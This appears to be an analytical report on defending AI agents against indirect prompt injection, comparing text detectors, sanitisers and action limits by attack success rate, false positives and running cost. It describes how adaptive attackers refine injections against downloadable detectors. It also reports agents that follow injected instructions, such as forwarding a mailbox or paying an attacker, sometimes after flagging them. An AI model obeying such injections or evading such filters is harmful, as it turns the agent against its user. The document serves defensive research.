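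Having to evade a defence while keeping the attack working does seem to make an attacker's task harder. On Gemini, the median number of queries rose from 13 without a defence to between 21 and 46 with the text detectors, and some searches failed. This fits the trade-off that Geng and colleagues predicted for PISanitizer. But the extra effort has been small in every large test, because current agents follow such a wide range of texts that an attacker can avoid those a filter recognises and still have many others to try.

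### Do real attackers get this many attempts?

Someone who plants an instruction in an email usually doesn't see the agent's reasoning or the detector's confidence score, and can't reset the mailbox and try again 800 times. Wang and colleagues say that an attacker with full knowledge of the defence is unrealistic but useful as a worst case. The tests also help the attacker by letting the search tailor its text to one known user task. A real attacker often has to write the text before the user has asked for anything.

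The best evidence for this objection comes from the BrowseSafe++ dataset. Its original injections, mostly collected from live websites, succeeded on at most 4.0% of tasks with any of the seven agents. Most real attackers evidently don't tune their text to a particular agent, or at least not to these seven. The figure may be too low if the filters used to build the dataset missed the subtler attacks.

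Real attacks change over time. Chen and colleagues sorted the injections by attack type, position on the page and goal, and found 481 combinations by the end of 2025. By September 2026, another 133 had appeared. A detector trained on last year's attacks therefore has to deal with some it has never seen, although this doesn't show that attackers were responding to any particular detector.

Nasr and colleagues say they used a strong attacker because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. Security researchers also normally assume that an attacker knows the system. A test that fails to break a defence can't prove that the defence is secure, and a test with a weak attacker proves even less. Both sides largely agree that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

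The remaining disagreement is about determined attackers, who may need less access than the objection assumes. Datta and colleagues point out that detectors are often fixed and open to repeated queries from outsiders. Anyone can download Prompt Guard, PIGuard or Protect AI's classifier, and many commercial agents are open to anyone with an account. An attacker can therefore test attacks on a private copy, with full feedback and no risk of being noticed, and send only the version that works. This requires the copy to be close enough to the real system. An agent with a private detector, an unusual prompt or an unpredictable user would be harder to test against in advance.

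How well an attack carries over from one system to another is therefore an important unknown. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the 1,024 tasks. But the search could produce a different text for each agent, so this result doesn't show that any single text works against all seven.

An attacker can also make up for a low success rate by choosing many targets. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, a single attempt still succeeded 1.4% of the time. At that rate, an injection read by 1,000 agents would succeed about 14 times, compared with about 40 without the detector. Preventing about 26 attacks would benefit the users concerned, but an organisation that would suffer serious harm from a single breach can't rely on a filter to prevent it, even if the attacker never adapts.

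Failed attempts could warn the defender, which none of these tests takes into account. An attacker who needs 17 attempts on a live system may have several texts flagged, and an operator could block the sender after the first few. This works best if the attempts come from one source and someone looks at the flags. When attacks are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the few real ones are easy to overlook.

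The results by number of attempts suggest that the dispute matters mainly for attackers with fewer than about eight tries. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, most of the rise in the ASR came in the first eight attempts, and 16 attempts brought it only to 69.6%. Limiting an attacker to eight attempts instead of 64 would therefore help much less than limiting the attacker to one. However, after each failed attempt, the attacker received a detailed account of why it had failed. Eight attempts without feedback would presumably achieve much less, and a test that varied the feedback but not the number of attempts would measure the difference.

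## How are the two used in practice, and does combining them help?

Combining defences helps most when the second does a different job from the first. A second text detector adds false positives and tends to miss the same attacks as the first, while a check on the agent's actions can stop an attack that got past a filter.

### What companies report

The best-known commercial filters are detectors. Google's Model Armor and Microsoft's Prompt Shields check text before a model reads it. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines Prompt Guard 2 with a second model that reviews the agent's reasoning for signs that an injection has redirected the agent.

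Anthropic trains its models to resist injections and adds safeguards, including classifiers that scan untrusted content. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives attack success rates for browser agents with and without the safeguards, against an adaptive attacker who had 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
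|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards stopped between 5% and 23% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the improved ones stopped between 80% and 86%. With the improved safeguards, even Haiku, the smallest model, had a lower attack success rate than Opus 4.5 had alone.

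These percentages are the share of individual attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments in which at least one attack worked. If each attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 1.4% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed in about 76% of environments. That share would be much lower if the successes came from a few weak environments.

Repeated attempts greatly increased attack success against a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. According to figures from its February 2026 system card, reported by VentureBeat, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt without safeguards, and 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%, a relative reduction of about 27%. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts even without safeguards, so a detector could not have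 improved the result but could still have flagged harmless code.

Newer models resist more attacks by themselves. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

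With zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and a different attacker might do better. Chen and colleagues built an adaptive attacker that succeeded on 30.7% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the same family. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5, and OpenAI has said that a full solution is unlikely.

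None of these company figures comes with a false positive rate, so they don't show how much harmless text the safeguards block. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at the browser company Perplexity, do publish one for BrowseSafe-Guard.

### Stacked detectors

Suppose a system runs two detectors and blocks any text that either one flags. Let f₁ and f₂ be their false positive rates, and let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of attacks they miss. The combined rates then have these limits:

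max(f₁, f₂) ≤ combined FPR ≤ f₁ + f₂

combined miss rate ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

If two detectors miss attacks independently, their combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates, m₁ × m₂. Two detectors with 90% recall each would then catch 99% of attacks together. If they miss the same attacks, recall stays at 90%, but the false-positive rate can still double because they may flag different harmless texts.

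Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, classify each web page in three formats, which is like running three detectors. Their results show how much the missed attacks can overlap. The single-format recall figures below are calculated from the reported accuracy and false positive rate.

| Page format | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | 73.6% | 30.3% |
| Markdown | 62.0% | 14.8% |
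| Accessibility tree | 73.7% | 35.0% |
| Flagged in any format | 87.7% | Between 35% and 80% |

If the misses had been independent, the combination would have had 97.4% recall, missing 2.6% of attacks. It actually missed 12.3%, almost five times as many. Chen and colleagues don't report the combined FPR, but it must lie between the highest single rate and the sum of all three. If the false positives were independent, it would be about 61%.

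Detectors based on different models might share fewer errors than one model applied to three formats. But an attack that looks like ordinary text is hard to catch for any detector that relies only on wording. Requiring two detectors to flag a text before the system blocks it lowers the FPR, but the system then misses every attack that either detector misses.

Combining different kinds of defence has a better record. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to stop users from extracting secrets from a system prompt, which is direct rather than indirect injection. An adaptive attacker making ten attempts per round broke an input detector in 39 rounds and each of four prompting defences in at most 277. With all five combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none leaked a secret.

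The combination had no leaks once an output filter was added. The filter blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, and the study counted leaks by searching for much the same text. A secret leaked in altered form could therefore pass the filter and go uncounted. Swept AI, the company behind the study, also sells security testing.

### A detector that triggers a sanitiser

A sanitiser that runs on every tool output adds time and sometimes damages clean text. *CausalArmor*, mostly the work of Google researchers, describes a system that sanitises a tool output only when it seems to be driving the agent's next action. The check runs when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or making a payment:

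1. A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates how probable the proposed action is given everything the agent has read.
2. It repeats the calculation without the user's request, then without each tool output in turn.
3. If removing a tool output lowers the probability more than removing the request does, Gemini 2.5 Flash sanitises that output. It sees the user's request and the proposed tool.
4. The system blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the suspect text, and the agent chooses its action again.

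For a proposed action Y, the influence of a piece of context X is:

Δ(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|

C is the full context, and |Y| is the length of the action in tokens. CausalArmor sanitises a tool output S if Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ, where U is the user's request and τ is a margin, zero by default, that the operator can raise to sanitise more often.

In the invoice example, suppose the agent proposes a 20-token call to forward the mailbox. In invented numbers, the call's log probability is −4 with the full context, −6 without the user's request and −54 without the email. Dividing each drop by the 20 tokens gives the request an influence of 0.1 and the email an influence of 2.5, so CausalArmor sanitises the email.

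A legitimate payment might also trigger the check, because the account number comes from the email and the agent could hardly guess it. But the false alarm would only make the system clean the email, and the payment could still go ahead if the sanitiser kept the account number. The system can therefore tolerate more false positives from this check than from a detector that blocks the email.

The table shows AgentDojo results with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent. Time is relative to an undefended agent on clean tasks. Utility under attack is averaged over three fixed attacks, and the ASR is the highest of the three.

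| Defence | Benign utility | Time | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 1.00 | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Protect AI detector | 58.8% | 1.04 | 56.2% | 6.1% |
| PIGuard | 64.9% | 1.06 | 29.0% | 0.8% |
| PromptArmor | 77.3% | 1.78 | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| CausalArmor | 86.6% | 1.22 | 87.7% | 0.1% |

In a test by CausalArmor's developers, CausalArmor stopped slightly more attacks than PromptArmor, which runs on every tool output. With CausalArmor, the agent completed nine more of the 97 clean tasks than with PromptArmor, but six fewer than with no defence. If one task in 1,000 contained the most successful of the three attacks, the agent would complete about 700 fewer clean tasks for each attack CausalArmor stopped, and about 1,800 fewer for each attack PromptArmor stopped.

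Blanking out the reasoning matters because an agent may already have accepted a false claim in the injection by the time the system removes it. Without this step, the average attack success rate across all tests rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

The second benchmark was DoomArena, in which the attacker is a language model that reads the conversation and can rewrite the shop database used by the agent. Without a defence, the ASR was 88.9% and benign utility was 73.6%. With PIGuard, the ASR was 5.6% and utility was 55.1%. With CausalArmor, the ASR was 3.7% and utility was 71.0%. Although the attacker tailors its text to each conversation, this is a weaker test than a search with hundreds of attempts on the same task.

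*CausalArmor* also gives a bound on the chance that an attack succeeds:

Pr(success) ≤ T · M · exp(−(β + γ))

T is the number of steps, and M is the number of malicious actions available. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the correct action when the suspect text is absent, and γ measures how much the sanitised text still favours that action. With 10 steps, 20 malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the bound is about 0.9%. The bound holds only if the sanitiser works well enough to make γ positive, which an adaptive attacker would try to prevent.

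The check measures one tool output at a time, so it can miss the combined influence of several outputs. It also does not cover attacks that change only the agent's written answer, because those involve no privileged action. Its developers recommend using it alongside limited tool permissions and user confirmation of risky actions.

### A filter backed by limits on actions

SPILLWAY, by Lim and colleagues, combines a rule-based sanitiser with a check on the target of each action, such as a recipient or an account. A target passes if the user named it, or if a read-only tool returned it in a structured field and the same value does not appear in free text. A few fixed rules allow other cases, and a local model can restore some refused actions.

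In the invoice example, the attacker's forwarding address appears only in the body of the email, so the check blocks forwarding to it. The check would also block a payment to an account number that appears only in the body. The local model could then allow the payment if the user had asked for it, but not if the sanitiser had removed the account number as part of a suspected injection.

Lim and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack on three small models in all four environments. With the defence in place, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 30.5% to zero across 2,847 attacked cases. Benign utility fell from 54.0% to 52.2%, and utility under attack rose from 41.7% to 47.4%. With a text detector instead, ASR was 6.0% and benign utility was 33.2%.

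One of the sanitiser's rules targets this attack's tags, but with Qwen3 8B as the agent, the attack success rate with the action check was zero in every environment even without the sanitiser. The sanitiser mainly improved utility under attack, by about the same amount in Travel and Slack.

The action check can't stop an injection from making an agent send false information to a legitimate recipient or give the user a misleading answer. It also needs someone to declare, for each new set of tools, which arguments name a recipient or other target.

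Progent instead limits actions with a policy, written by a language model, that lists which tool calls the agent may make and with which arguments. Ordinary code checks every call against the policy, which the model can update as the agent works. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested Progent without a filter, using Qwen2.5 7B as the agent. The paper used a handwritten adaptive attack designed to make the policy model treat the attacker's action as legitimate.

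| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| ASR, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| ASR, Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASR, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did not raise the average ASR, but it may have been weak, since its gentler wording probably made the agent less likely to follow it. The researchers also note that they tested only one small agent model, one family of attacks and eight user tasks per environment. They left out Travel because the agent got stuck in long loops, and Workspace adds no evidence because the attack failed there even without Progent. They conclude that the result is consistent with action limits being harder to defeat than detectors, but doesn't establish it.

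Lim and colleagues replayed injections that an automated search had optimised against Progent, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. Progent's ASR rose from 7.6% under the standard attack to 12.4% in Slack, and from 2.9% to 12.1% in Travel. The same optimised injections had ASRs of 57.1% and 32.9% against an undefended agent, so Progent still prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

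SPILLWAY had an ASR of zero on these injections, but the search had not targeted SPILLWAY. Lim and colleagues also replayed attacks from a model trained by reinforcement learning. These attacks succeeded 56.8% of the time without a defence and 0.6% with SPILLWAY. They didn't adapt to SPILLWAY either, so its resistance to adaptive attacks is still unknown.

### When a model flags an injection and follows it anyway

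In 74% of the cases where one of the fifteen models Chen and colleagues tested followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged that page in a separate test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. On 19.0% of pages, Llama 3.1 8B followed an injection that it had failed to detect.

This supports a separate detection step, because withholding every page that the model flagged would have prevented about three-quarters of these failures.

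The benefit is probably smaller in practice, partly because Chen and colleagues counted a model as following an injection if its reply or tool calls showed this, even if the attacker did not achieve a defined goal. In their stricter test, which required the attacker to achieve one, the original injections succeeded on only 2.1% of tasks with Sonnet 5. Many of the cases a detection step would catch may therefore do little damage.

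Sonnet 5 also flagged 21% of clean Markdown pages, so using it to screen the pages it reads would block many harmless ones. A small trained detector could screen them with fewer false positives, though an attacker who adapts could still get past either.

### What the filters cost to run

At $0.18 per 1,000 pages, BrowseSafe-Guard could check 20 million pages for about $3,600. The frontier models that Chen and colleagues tested as detectors would cost between $379,000 and $3.6 million for the same pages. The BrowseSafe-Guard figure covers only the time a rented processor spends checking pages, so an operator with little traffic would also pay for idle time.

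False positives can cost more than running the detector. BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flags about 13.5 of every 1,000 clean HTML pages. If each false flag wasted ten cents of a user's time, the total would be $1.35 per 1,000 pages, more than seven times the cost of running the detector. A slightly more expensive detector with a lower false-positive rate could therefore save money.

Sanitising can also slow the agent down. On clean tasks in the *CausalArmor* tests, an agent with PromptArmor took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as one with no defence, because PromptArmor calls a large model for every tool output. An agent with CausalArmor took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long.

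The overhead of action limits ranges from very small to very large. In the tests by Lim and colleagues, SPILLWAY added less than half a second and less than one model call per clean task. In the June 2026 test, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls as an undefended agent, mostly to write and update its policy.

### A cheap first layer or false assurance?

The case for filters is that they stop many attacks with few drawbacks, and they can be useful without stopping every one. Most injections that Chen and colleagues collected from live websites were not tuned to the agents they tested, and BrowseSafe-Guard prevented two-thirds of the few that worked on the first attempt. A sanitiser can also keep the agent on task while a check on the agent's actions provides the security, as in SPILLWAY.

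A good test result may persuade an operator to give an agent more access than the filter can protect. A company might let its agent read outside email and make payments because a detector caught 98% of attacks on a benchmark. If the detector then fails against an attacker who adapts to it, the company is worse off than if it had not let the agent make payments.

Whether this happens depends on how much extra access the operator grants. Let A₀ be the attack success rate without the filter and A the rate with it. If the extra access multiplies the damage from a successful attack by k, expected damage rises when:

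k > A₀ / A

In the BrowseSafe-Guard test, the filter reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 4.0% to 1.4% when the attacker had one attempt. If the operator then gave the agent more powers, a successful attack would have to become almost 2.9 times as damaging to cancel the filter's benefit. With 64 attempts, the ASR fell only from 93.6% to 84.2%, so an increase in damage of just over 11% would cancel the benefit. Giving an agent that could only read email the power to make payments would probably increase the damage by much more than that.

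An operator can avoid this problem by setting the agent's permissions as if there were no filter, then adding one if it prevents enough attacks to justify the harmless text it blocks.
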